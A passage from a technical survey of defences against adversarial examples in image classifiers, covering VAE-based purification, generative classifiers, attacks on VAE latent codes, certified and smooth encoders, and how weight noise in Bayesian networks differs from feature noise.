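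The VAE did even better against the largest changes computed on a different network, with 87.3% accuracy before fine-tuning. Its training had not included this kind of attack, so it had learned something more general than the gradients of one classifier. Thirteen readings of the same radio signal are closely related, and a VAE can use those relations to spot readings that don't fit. This benefit comes from reconstruction, and Khan and colleagues did not test what the random draw adds.

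### Correcting the image at test time

A VAE can also score an image instead of replacing it. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the ELBO as the score. Attacked images tend to have a lower ELBO than clean ones because the VAE reconstructs them badly or encodes them in an unusual part of its latent space. The method looks for a small correction to the pixels that raises the ELBO.

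The procedure is PGD applied to the ELBO. It starts from a random correction within 8/255, takes 32 steps along the sign of the gradient, and clips the correction to the limit after each step. It does this from 16 starting points and keeps the correction with the best score. The encoder then processes the corrected image, and a classifier predicts the label from $z$. The encoder, decoder and classifier are trained together, with the classification loss added to the usual VAE loss.

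Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which this must work. Suppose that a person would give the same label to every image within a distance $\tau$ of the original, and that the VAE reproduces clean images to within $\kappa$. Let the attack and the correction each be no larger than $(\tau - \kappa)/2$, and suppose that the VAE also reproduces the corrected image to within $\kappa$. The reconstruction is then at most

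$$\frac{\tau - \kappa}{2} + \frac{\tau - \kappa}{2} + \kappa = \tau$$

away from the original, so a person would still give it the right label. The classifier must also agree with what a person would see in every image that the decoder can draw. Nobody can check this, and training the classifier and decoder on the same $z$ only encourages it.

On CIFAR-10, with a 50-layer network and changes of up to 8/255, the VAE classifier without correction had 0.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the VAE's latent features alone gave no protection. With the correction, accuracy was 63.2% under the same attack, which did not account for the correction, and 57.2% under BPDA. The correction reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 94.8% to 85.1%. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, to 43.0% on unaltered images and 16.9% under BPDA.

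Yang and colleagues used a smaller network to separate the effect of the VAE from that of the search for a correction. They applied the same kind of search to an ordinary autoencoder with a classifier, using reconstruction error as the score. The autoencoder kept 0.7% accuracy under BPDA, while the VAE kept 43.0% when the search used reconstruction error and 47.4% when it used the full ELBO. Training as a VAE evidently made the search far more effective, and this is some of the better evidence for VAEs as defences. However, the comparison concerns the trained weights and doesn't show whether random draws at test time contribute anything.

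The BPDA attack ignores how the correction changes in response to the attack. Exact differentiation would not help much, because each step of the correction keeps only the signs of a gradient, and signs don't change smoothly. An attacker could learn how the correction will respond by replacing the signs with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Joshi and colleagues found a gap between approximate and exact gradients, which is a reason to regard 57.2% as an upper bound that may be well above the true figure.

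### VAEs and diffusion models as purifiers

Most of the recent competing methods are purifiers such as DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove noise in many small steps. Yang and colleagues collected published CIFAR-10 results for several purifiers at 8/255.

| Model used for purification | Strongest standard attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised network (2021) | 53.6% | 3.7% |
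| Score-based model (2021) | 85.5% | 33.7% |
| Energy-based model (2021) | 78.9% | 54.9% |
| Diffusion model (DiffPure, 2022) | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Diffusion model (2023) | 70.3% | 56.9% |
| VAE with test-time correction | 63.1% | 57.2% |

The VAE is slightly ahead in the last column, but it was tested only against BPDA, a weaker attack than the one used on the diffusion models, which had gradients designed for them. The diffusion models also protected a much larger classifier. On this evidence, the VAE and the better diffusion model seem roughly level, though the VAE has been tested less thoroughly.

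Purifiers that rebuild the image in a single pass are further behind DiffPure. Defense-VAE kept 44% to 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that did not take the defence into account, while DiffPure kept 56.0% even when Liu and colleagues averaged ten draws per attack step. The limits on the attacker differed between the two tests, so the figures are not directly comparable. But VAE reconstructions of photographs also tend to be blurry, which lowers a classifier's accuracy even without an attack.

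In 2025, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* raised doubts about denoising that weaken the case for diffusion. They do not help the case for VAEs, which also rely on cleaning the image. Khan and colleagues, in 2026, did not compare their VAE with a diffusion model, but their results show that a VAE still has an advantage in speed. It adds only 0.65 milliseconds to each prediction, while a diffusion model has to run a large network many times. The test-time correction gives up much of this advantage because each prediction then needs roughly 100 times as much computation.

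All these figures are also far below the roughly 75% accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack. When Yang and colleagues added their correction to an adversarially trained network, its accuracy was 60.5% under the adaptive attack, compared with 58.7% under AutoAttack without the correction. The correction therefore added two points at most, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by two points.

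### Picking the class that explains the image best

An ordinary classifier learns only what separates cats from dogs, so it can rely on any detail that happens to differ. A generative classifier learns what each animal looks like and then applies Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of "cat" given the image is proportional to the probability of the image given "cat", times how common cats are. To change the answer, an attacker has to make the image a better example of a dog than of a cat, according to the classifier's models of the two animals. This should be difficult if adversarial examples lie far from the natural images of every class.

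Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built such a classifier from VAEs and called it deep Bayes. For each class $c$, an encoder that receives both the image and the class label proposes $K$ values of $z$, and the classifier estimates how probable the image and class are together:

$$\log p(x, c) \approx \log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x, z_k, c)}{q(z_k \mid x, c)}.$$

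Dividing by $q$ corrects for the encoder producing some values of $z$ more often than others. Li and colleagues used ten draws per class and chose the class with the highest estimate. Unlike the noise in VIB, these random draws are used to approximate an integral over $z$, and the answer stops being random when there are enough of them.

An image can get a high probability for the right class and still be close to the decision boundary. Suppose that the best "cat" reconstruction of a small colour photograph has a squared error of 20 and the best "dog" reconstruction 26. With a decoder variance of 0.1, the log-likelihood is $6/0.2 = 30$ nats higher for "cat", which makes the classifier practically certain. But if the two reconstructions are a distance of 4 apart and stay fixed, the boundary is only $6/(2 \times 4) = 0.75$ away from the image. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves the image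 a distance of 1.74, which could be enough to cross the boundary. The near-certainty would also leave almost no gradient in the usual loss, so a standard attack might fail even though the boundary is close.

Li and colleagues compared four generative designs with three that model the label more directly. One of the latter, DBX, has the same structure as VIB, in which the image determines $z$ and $z$ determines the label. They also included a Bayesian neural network with dropout. All the classifiers averaged over ten random samples, yet the generative ones resisted attacks better. If that result were sound, it would mean that modelling the image helps more than noise does.

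The generative designs classified over 98% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly, but two of them scored below 50% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues therefore ran the main comparison on a simpler task, telling airplanes from frogs, where accuracy was over 90%. For all ten classes, they applied the generative classifier to features from a conventional network instead of to pixels. They report that this combination was much more robust than the conventional network alone.

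They added detectors that reject suspicious inputs, such as those whose estimated $\log p(x, c)$ for the predicted class is far below its average for training images. With thresholds set to reject 5% of clean training images, the detectors caught many successful attacks. However, the attacker in these tests could differentiate through the classifier but did not know that a detector existed.

### Searching for $z$, and rejecting odd inputs

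The encoder is a weak point in deep Bayes. Even if an attacked image of a cat has a high likelihood under the "cat" model, the encoder may produce poor values of $z$, which make the estimate for "cat" too low. The attacker can therefore exploit the encoder without finding an image that the generative model itself would classify as a dog.

Schott and colleagues (2018) avoided this with a method they called analysis by synthesis. They trained a separate VAE for each MNIST digit. At test time they did not use the encoders. Instead, they used gradient descent to search for the $z$ with which each decoder best reproduces the image, then chose the digit with the best score. The search replaces the random draw, so it matters little whether an attacker can predict the random numbers. Like the correction by Yang and colleagues, the search is hard to differentiate through, which makes the defence's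 robustness harder to test. Each class needs its own search, so the computation grows with the number of classes.

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2019) used a single VAE whose prior is a mixture of Gaussians, with one component for each class. The encoder places an image near the component for its class, and the defence rejects images that it encodes too far from that component. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022) list this among the defences that reject adversarial examples instead of repairing them, in *Adaptive Test-Time Defense with the Manifold Hypothesis*, an early version of their work on purification.

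With ten latent variables and components of spread 1, for example, 99.9% of draws from a component lie within 5.4 of its centre, so an image encoded at a distance of 8 would be highly suspicious. An attacker could aim for the middle of another class's component, but the decoder would then produce an image of that class, which should look different from the input. A check on the reconstruction error can catch this, so the attacker has to pass both checks. Neither check relies on randomness. Refusing to answer is useful only where the system has a fallback.

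### How deep Bayes fared, and what replaced the VAE

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences, including deep Bayes, and substantially reduced the accuracy of each, in most cases to no better than that of an undefended baseline. They describe two strategies as important for attacking deep Bayes. One is to find the components whose failure is enough to defeat the whole defence, and concentrate on them. The other is to choose an objective that is easier to optimise than the obvious one.

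One objective they recommend against detectors is the feature adversary, in which the attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and changes the input until its features at some inner layer match that image's. This attack is well suited to a generative classifier that works on the features of a conventional network. If the features of an attacked frog match those of a real airplane, the generative model classifies the frog as an airplane, and a detector based on the same features has nothing unusual to reject. The generative part may be sound, but the conventional network that supplies its features is still as easy to fool.

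A generative classifier from 2025 applies the idea to a stronger image model, a visual autoregressive model. This model converts an image into a sequence of discrete codes and predicts them in order, from a coarse outline to fine detail. For each class, the classifier multiplies the predicted probabilities to get the probability of the whole sequence, then chooses the class with the highest one. Using this model addresses deep Bayes's poor accuracy on photographs. It also removes the integral over $z$, so the classifier needs no random draw.

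## Attacks on the VAE's own latent features

A classifier that works from $z$, or from an image decoded from $z$, needs an encoder that maps similar images to similar distributions. An attack on the VAE itself tests whether the encoder does this. The attacker changes an image slightly so that the encoder's distribution moves to another part of the latent space and the decoder produces a different image. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the result in advance, for example making a picture of a 7 come out as a 0, while an untargeted attack only has to cause a large change in the reconstruction.

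### The early attacks

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, first tried to bring the VAE's output close to a target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. Attacking the latent distribution worked better. For an image $x$ and a target $x_t$, they looked for the change $d$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x + d)\,\|\,q(z \mid x_t)\big) + C\,\|d\|,$$

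where a larger $C$ makes large changes more costly. For Gaussian encoders, this KL divergence depends only on the means and spreads. The attacker therefore needs no random draws, and has no noisy gradients to average.

Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 values of $C$ on each of 25 pairs of images, from MNIST and from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They found that the reconstruction moved towards the target roughly in proportion to the distortion, with no sudden switch. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, which have no noise.

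A classifier's scores also changed in proportion to the distortion, but its label changes as soon as one score overtakes another. A classifier built on latent features can therefore fail before the reconstruction has changed much. In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attached a classifier to the 50 latent variables of a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with an extra network that scores how real its outputs look. The classifier was 98% accurate on MNIST. A targeted attack reduced its accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time, but many of the reconstructions did not turn into the chosen digit.

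Kos and colleagues changed a VAE's reconstructions by altering the input so that its latent code matched the target's. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 attacked images were reconstructed as convincing zeros, compared with about 5 when the attack used the VAE's loss instead. In these attacks, the latent code was the encoder's mean. When they sampled the code at random instead, most reconstructions changed little and the attack generally still worked, although they judged this by eye.

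The distortions were fairly large. On MNIST, the typical change per pixel was about a tenth of the range from black to white. In a sample of 12 attacked SVHN images, two looked like zeros before they reached the VAE. But random noise of the same size had no significant effect on the MNIST reconstructions.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on a classifier or a success threshold. They plotted the distance between the reconstruction and the target against the distortion of the input, scaled both axes to run from 0 to 1, and measured the area under the curve. An area near 1 means the attack made little progress even with large distortions. They compared simple and convolutional VAEs with DRAW, a VAE that builds its image over several steps, and averaged the results over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA.

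| Model | Attack on latent code | Attack on output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 0.95 | 0.47 |

DRAW without attention looks three times as resistant as a simple VAE under the latent attack alone, but the two are equally resistant to the output attack. An attacker can choose whichever attack works better, so only the lower figure in each row matters. No attack in the study produced a convincing target without visibly distorting the input, so these VAEs were harder to attack than ordinary classifiers.

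### The Camuto criterion

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, defined robustness in a way that allows for the random draw. Let $g$ be the decoder, and take the reconstruction from the mean, $g(\mu(x))$, as the reference. The VAE is $r$-robust to a change $\delta$ if more than half of all draws still land within a distance $r$ of the reference:

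$$P\big(\|g(\mu(x+\delta) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon) - g(\mu(x))\| \le r\big) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The margin $R$ is the size below which the VAE is $r$-robust to every change. Camuto and colleagues showed that, to a first approximation,

$$R \;\ge\; \frac{\min_i \sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p_r)}{\|J(x)\|_F}.$$

Here $p_r$ is the share of draws that land within $r$ without an attack. $J$ contains the slope of every latent mean with respect to every pixel, and $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The numerator is the radius that randomised smoothing gives for two outcomes, "within $r$" and "outside $r$". Dividing by $\|J\|_F$ converts a distance in the latent space into a distance in pixels.

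The bound is exact only while the encoder's mean is linear in the image, so it does not guarantee a deep network's robustness to a large attack. It also ignores changes in the encoder's spread. Camuto and colleagues justified this omission by attacking 25 images for each of several VAEs, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and finding that nearly all the damage came through the mean.

In the toy VAE with one latent variable, the image is a single number and the decoder outputs $z$ unchanged. With $\beta = 1$, the encoder's mean is $0.75x$ and its standard deviation is 0.5. For $r = 1$, 95.4% of draws land within $r$ of the mean when there is no attack, so the bound is $0.5 \times 1.69 / 0.75 = 1.13$. The exact margin is 1.33, because an attack of that size moves the mean by 1 and half the draws then fall outside $r$.

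The noise does not increase this margin, since the reconstruction would also leave the permitted range at 1.33 without it. With a spread of 1 and the same slope, the exact margin would fall slightly, to 1.24, and the bound would fall to 0.63, because fewer draws land within $r$ even without an attack. Camuto and colleagues acknowledge this side effect but expect it to matter only when the noise is large. In this example, more noise can help only if training with it changes the slopes of the encoder or the decoder.

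Raising $\beta$ does change the encoder's slope. With the decoder held fixed, the toy case gives the following margins.

| $\beta$ | Slope of the mean | Spread | Bound on margin | Exact margin | Reconstruction of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 0.69 |

The margin grows because the encoder responds less to its input, which also makes the reconstruction worse. The criterion compares the attacked reconstruction with the VAE's unattacked reconstruction, not with the original image, so a VAE that produced the same output for every input would have an infinite margin.

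### The dispute over beta

Camuto and colleagues tested the two parts of the bound on real VAEs. When they trained MNIST models with a constant of up to 1 added to every spread, the margin grew with the constant. Penalising the slopes directly made the VAEs worse at generating images, so the researchers varied $\beta$ instead. As $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 10, the spreads and margins grew and the slopes shrank. The original image also remained more probable given the attacked encoding when $\beta$ was larger. If $\beta$ was too large, the reconstructions were so poor that the VAE failed the criterion even without an attack.

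*Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2023) supports this. It measures robustness by how much the encoder stretches small input changes in different directions, and these scores correlate with $\beta$.

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, used other measures and were less convinced that raising $\beta$ improves robustness. When they attacked Fashion-MNIST VAEs, the KL divergence between the original and attacked encodings fell as $\beta$ rose, which looks like better robustness. But the reconstructions of the attacked images still looked more like the target than like the original, and the changes to the input were no easier to see.

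The KL divergence can fall without any gain in robustness. If the two distributions have equal standard deviations, doubling both cuts the divergence to a quarter, even if the attack moves the means just as far. A larger $\beta$ also brings the encodings of different images closer together. In these VAEs, the KL term of the loss fell from 15.1 nats per image at $\beta = 1$ to 3.9 at $\beta = 10$, so the attacker probably didn't have to move the encoding as far to reach the target.

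Both sets of results can be right. Camuto and colleagues measured how large a change has to be before the reconstruction moves away from its usual position. Kuzina and colleagues checked whether an attack of a given size reached its target. A larger $\beta$ can increase the change needed to move the reconstruction and still leave it smaller than the attack.

Kuzina and colleagues also attacked NVAE, a much deeper VAE with many levels of latent variables, trained on CelebA. They measured visual similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. When they attacked only the top level, the altered faces had a similarity of 0.99 to the originals, but the reconstructions of the altered faces had a similarity of only 0.25 to the reconstructions of the originals and 0.51 to those of the targets. The altered faces had higher anomaly scores than real ones, which might let a defender reject them, but Kuzina and colleagues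 did not design the attack to keep those scores low.

For a defence, classification matters more than reconstruction. The same three researchers tested it in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) by training a linear classifier on the latent means, using the most robust of three $\beta$ values (2, 5 and 10). On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, accuracy was 11%, compared with 8% for an ordinary VAE. With changes of up to 0.2, it was 1%, compared with 5%. On Fashion-MNIST, both scored 0% at the smaller limit. A larger $\beta$ hardly helped these classifiers, whatever its effect on the margin.

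### Why the training loss leaves gaps

In *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) traced the weakness to the ELBO, which does not constrain the encoder's output for inputs away from the training images.

By the same reasoning, $\beta$ cannot fix the problem directly, because it only changes the weight of a term that training still computes at the same images. Any effect on nearby images depends on how the network happens to behave between the training images, which may be why the benefit of $\beta$ varied so much between tests.

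In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020), Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues showed that the gap includes images the VAE itself can produce. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured MNIST digit with an ordinary VAE, the picture drifted away from the original. They also showed that, with a finite training set, even perfectly minimising the VAE's loss would not guarantee that the encoder and decoder agree.

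### Smooth encoders and certified VAEs

A smooth encoder is trained on altered images as well as the originals. At each training step, an attack searches for a small change to the image that moves its encoding as far as possible, and the loss penalises the distance between the original and altered images' encodings. This form of adversarial training needs no labels because the penalty depends only on the encoder's output.

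The autoencoding VAE avoids the computation needed to run attacks. Its decoder produces an image from $z$, the encoder encodes that image again as $z'$, and the loss penalises the distance between $z$ and $z'$. The decoder supplies extra training images close to the real ones. The method can also repair an already trained VAE without the original data.

Kuzina and colleagues collected results for both methods on coloured MNIST digits alongside their own. The table gives digit classification accuracy at two limits on the change to each pixel value.

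| Model | No attack | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| Beta-VAE | 88% | 8% | 5% |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94% | 89% | 2% |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97% | 88% | 55% |
| VAE with Markov chain correction | 42% | 16% | 11% |

The smooth encoders and the autoencoding VAE did far better, but their figures come from Cemgil and colleagues' own papers, and Cemgil's team may have tested differently from Kuzina's. Those papers also reported reconstruction errors about five times as high as that of Kuzina and colleagues' ordinary VAE. Kuzina and colleagues suspected that this was a mistake in the papers.

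The smooth encoder trained at a limit of 0.1 fell from 89% to 2% when the limit doubled to 0.2. It was protected only up to roughly the limit used in training, which suggests that the robustness came from the altered training images. All these VAEs have random features, but the ordinary one was still almost defenceless.

Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, constrained the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs. Suppose the constants are 2 for the encoder's mean and 3 for the decoder, and the spread is fixed. An input change of size 0.1 can then move the mean by at most 0.2 and the reconstruction, for any given draw, by at most 0.6. If the spread is 0.5, the overlap bound also limits the change in any class's averaged probability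 to at most 0.16.

These limits cover every image and every attack, but the limit of 0.6 on the reconstruction would also hold without noise, and only the overlap bound uses the random draw.

### Correcting $z$ with a Markov chain

Kuzina and colleagues' defence corrects $z$ at test time without changing the VAE. Like Schott and colleagues' analysis by synthesis, it searches for values of $z$ from which the decoder can reproduce the attacked image $x'$ well, but it starts the search from the encoder's $z$.

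The search uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain sampling. Each step gives $z$ a random push and then follows the gradient of

$$\log p(x' \mid z) + \log p(z)$$

for a short distance. The method accepts or rejects the new value with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, the chain samples from the exact distribution of $z$ given the attacked image. Kuzina and colleagues tried chains of 100 to 1,000 steps. Unlike the search in analysis by synthesis, the chain keeps wandering at random around the good values.

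They also proved a limit on the total variation distance between the corrected distribution and the encoder's distribution for the original image. It has three parts:

- the distance that remains because the chain has not run for long enough
- $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact one for the original image
- a term that vanishes as the attack gets smaller

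The theorem explains why the method might work but guarantees little in practice. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, and $K = 2$ nats alone brings the bound to 1. The last term also has no known value for an attack of any given size.

The correction restored reconstructions much better than classification accuracy. With changes of up to 0.1, the similarity between the attacked and original reconstructions rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on MNIST and from 0.36 to 0.96 on coloured MNIST. Classification accuracy under attack rose only from 8% to 25% on MNIST and from 0% to 14% on Fashion-MNIST. Without an attack, the correction lowered accuracy from 90% to 76% on MNIST and from 78% to 56% on Fashion-MNIST. Kuzina and colleagues' claim that the correction does not hurt performance on unaltered images is therefore true only of the reconstructions. Part of the loss in accuracy may arise because the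 classifier was trained on the encoder's means rather than on corrected values of $z$.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the correction. In a further test, Kuzina and colleagues included the chain in the attacker's objective and found it much harder to construct a successful attack. They counted this in the defence's favour and suggested that the chain's randomness might be responsible. But an attacker who knows about the chain can still use the simpler attack, so a weaker attack means the optimisation failed.

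### A stronger attack

In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason for such failures. The gradient passes back through every layer to reach the pixels, and each layer's weights rescale it. If a layer shrinks some directions almost to zero, the gradient along those directions disappears.

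Their attack, GRILL, measures how far the change has moved the features after each layer $k$, written $\delta_k$, and how far it has moved the final reconstruction, written $\delta^*$. It maximises

$$\delta^* \sum_k \delta_k.$$

By the product rule, the gradient of this includes $\delta^*$ times the gradient of each $\delta_k$. The gradients from early layers do not have to pass back through the later ones, so they remain even when the gradient of $\delta^*$ has vanished. A version that only summed the movements in the layers, without $\delta^*$, was weaker.

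Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested universal attacks, which add the same change to every image. The GRILL attack did substantially more damage than earlier attacks on NVAE, where many layers shrink the gradient severely. On a beta-VAE, whose layers shrink the gradient only mildly, GRILL was about as strong as the best earlier attack.

They then turned on the Markov chain correction and gave every attack full access to it. GRILL distorted the reconstruction more than the strongest earlier attack did, by the following amounts.

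| Model | Extra distortion with GRILL |
|---|---|
| NVAE | 102% |
| Beta-VAE | 78% |
| TC-VAE (a relative of the beta-VAE) | 35% |
| DiffAE (an autoencoder with a diffusion decoder) | 15% |

The beta-VAE result suggests that the correction had kept the older attacks from finding weaknesses, because GRILL had no such lead when the correction was off. The correction still reduced the total distortion. But a single change shared by all images is a weaker attack than one designed for each image, so even these figures probably overstate the correction's benefit.

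## How noise in features and noise in weights differ mathematically

A VAE has fixed weights and draws some of its features at random, whereas a Bayesian neural network (BNN) draws its weights at random and then computes each image's features deterministically. For one image, the two can produce exactly the same noise. They differ in how the noise in one image's features relates to the noise in another's, and in how the noise changes as the training set grows.

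### Bayesian neural networks

A BNN starts with a prior, a distribution over weights that describes which networks are plausible before training. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give a posterior, in which networks that fit the data well have a higher probability. The prediction for a new image is the average of all the networks' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

Nobody can compute this posterior for a network of useful size. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, approximated it by giving each weight its own independent Gaussian distribution, with a mean $m$ and a spread $s$. They drew each weight by reparameterisation, $w = m + s\epsilon$, just as a VAE draws $z$. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out, this doubles the number of parameters. Training minimises

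$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\big],$$

where $q$ is the approximate posterior, $p(w)$ is the prior and the sum runs over the training images.

This is the negative of an ELBO, with the weights in place of $z$. The VAE loss has a KL term for every image, while the BNN loss has a single KL term for the whole training set. Blundell and colleagues interpret noise in hidden units as uncertainty about a particular observation, and noise in weights as uncertainty about which network is right.

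### Where the two kinds of noise coincide

Suppose one unit in a layer receives features $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and outputs their weighted sum, $b = \sum_i a_i w_i$. If the weights are independent Gaussians, $b$ is also Gaussian. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, used this to skip the weights and draw the output directly:

$$b = \sum_i a_i m_i + \zeta \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 s_i^2},$$

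where $\zeta$ is a standard normal draw. The variance of the output is the sum of each weight's variance times the square of its incoming feature. For features of 2 and 1, weight means of 0.5 and 0.2, and weight spreads of 0.2 and 0.3, the output has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.5. A VAE encoder with the same mean and spread would produce exactly the same distribution.

This local reparameterisation was meant to speed up training. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, drawing separate weights for each image would take a million random numbers per image, while drawing the outputs takes a thousand. In a test on MNIST, Kingma and colleagues cut the time for one pass through the training data from 1,635 seconds to 7.4. The gradients were also less noisy.

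The equivalence extends to a whole network if every layer is fully connected, meaning that each output has its own weight for each input. For any one image, drawing each layer's outputs in turn produces the same distribution of final outputs as drawing all the weights first. Both versions therefore make the same average prediction for every image, and the same adversarial examples work against that average.

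### How the noise depends on the input

Weight noise grows in proportion to the features that enter the layer. If the features in the example double to 4 and 2, the mean rises to 2.4 and the spread to 1.0. A network can make feature noise of a fixed size ineffective by enlarging its features, but this does not work against weight noise, which grows in step with the signal. Training has to reduce the spreads of the weights relative to their means instead.

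A VAE computes the spread of its noise with a separate learned function, as does the SE-SNN classifier of Yu and colleagues, so the spread can fall as a feature grows. For example, $\ln(1 + e^{-a})$ falls from 0.69 to 0.13 as $a$ rises from 0 to 2. Independent weight noise cannot do this, because its variance is a sum of squares and each feature can only add to it.

This restriction can help a defence, because the overlap argument requires that an attack does not shrink the spread. A VAE's encoder does not guarantee this, but in a first layer whose weights all have the same spread, the spread of the output is proportional to the length of the image. A CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values of 0.5 has a length of about 28, and an attack at 8/255 moves it by at most 1.74, so the spread can change by only about 6%. Deeper layers have no such guarantee, because the attack may already have changed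 their inputs a lot.

### What a single draw determines

One draw of the weights defines a function that the network can apply to any number of images, whereas a feature draw normally belongs to one image. Two images that share a weight draw therefore receive correlated noise. If all the weights into a first-layer unit have the same spread, the correlation equals the cosine of the angle between the two images, which is about 0.998 for the CIFAR-10 image and its attacked version.

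This correlation matters when a black-box attacker compares the outputs for two slightly different images. If both go through the same weight draw, most of the noise cancels. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 example, the noise in the difference is about 22 times smaller than with a fresh draw for each image. Drawing new weights for every query avoids the problem but takes a lot of computation, so networks with noisy weights typically share one draw across a whole batch of training images, as Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) note in *Flipout*. If a deployed classifier worked the same way, an attacker could put the images they want to compare in one batch.

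Sharing one draw of weight noise across a batch also slows training. With a separate draw for each image, the variance of the gradient falls in inverse proportion to the batch size, but with a shared draw it levels off as the batch grows, because every image has the same disturbance. Wen and colleagues believe this is the main reason that feature noise is far more common than weight noise for preventing overfitting. Their remedy, flipout, multiplies the shared disturbance by a different pattern of random signs for each image. This roughly doubles the computation, but it brought the variance close to that of independent draws.

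A designer can also make a VAE's noise persist by reusing the same $\epsilon$ for every image. The noise in a given latent variable is then perfectly correlated between any two images, however different they are.

Some hardware produces both persistent and changing noise. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, studied a chip that stores weights as electrical conductances. Writing a weight to the chip introduces an error that stays, and reading it adds a new error each time. In their simulations, persistent and changing noise of the same size had the same effect on how often attacks succeeded.

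Convolutions add a correlation within a single image, because a convolutional layer applies the same set of weights, or filter, at every position. If two patches of sky are identical, a random filter adds the same noise to both, while a VAE-style layer would normally draw separate noise for each. If a later layer averages over 64 such patches, the standard deviation of the independent noise falls to an eighth, but the filter's noise is unchanged. Local reparameterisation is therefore no longer exact, because drawing noise separately at each position gives the right variance there but loses the correlation between positions. Feature noise can be correlated too, as in the experiments of Preble and colleagues, but the correlations have to be designed or learned.

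### The attacker's gradient

A linear classifier shows how each kind of noise affects an attack. Suppose an image is a vector of 100 pixel values with length 10, and the classifier picks the correct label if a weighted sum of the pixels is positive. The mean weight vector has length 1, and the weighted sum for this image is 2 on average.

One version of the classifier adds feature noise with a spread of 1 to the score. This noise does not depend on the image, so the gradient of the score is the mean weight vector on every draw. An attacker therefore needs only one draw to find the best direction for lowering the average score.

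The other version gives each weight a spread of 0.1. The score again has a spread of 1, but its gradient is the random weight vector. The random part of this vector has a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$, the same as the mean vector, and the random parts of two draws are nearly at right angles. The cosine between the gradients of two draws is therefore about $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. The table shows the effect of an attack with an $L_2$ size of 1. Before the attack, a single prediction is wrong 2.3% of the time in both versions.

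| Noise | Draws the attacker averages | Cosine with the mean weights | Cosine with the gradient of a fresh draw | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16% |
| Weight | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Weight | 10 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 14% |
| Weight | 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 15% |

Weight noise protects against an attacker who uses one draw of the weights. With 100 draws, the protection is almost gone, even though the attack is still at about 45 degrees to the gradient of any single draw. Däubener and Fischer's theorem uses this angle, but a large angle here does not mean that the attack fails more often than it would against equally large feature noise.

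The attacker can also avoid most of the averaging. By local reparameterisation, the score has the same distribution as $\sum_i x_i m_i + 0.1\,\zeta\,\|x\|_2$, where $\|x\|_2$ is the length of the image. Its gradient is the mean weight vector plus a random part with a typical length of 0.1, and two draws of the gradient have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Reparameterising the noise doesn't change the average loss or its gradient. Much of the difficulty in attacking a fully connected network with noisy weights may therefore come from computing the gradient in a way that needs more averaging than necessary.

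### Non-linear layers and a spread that depends on the image

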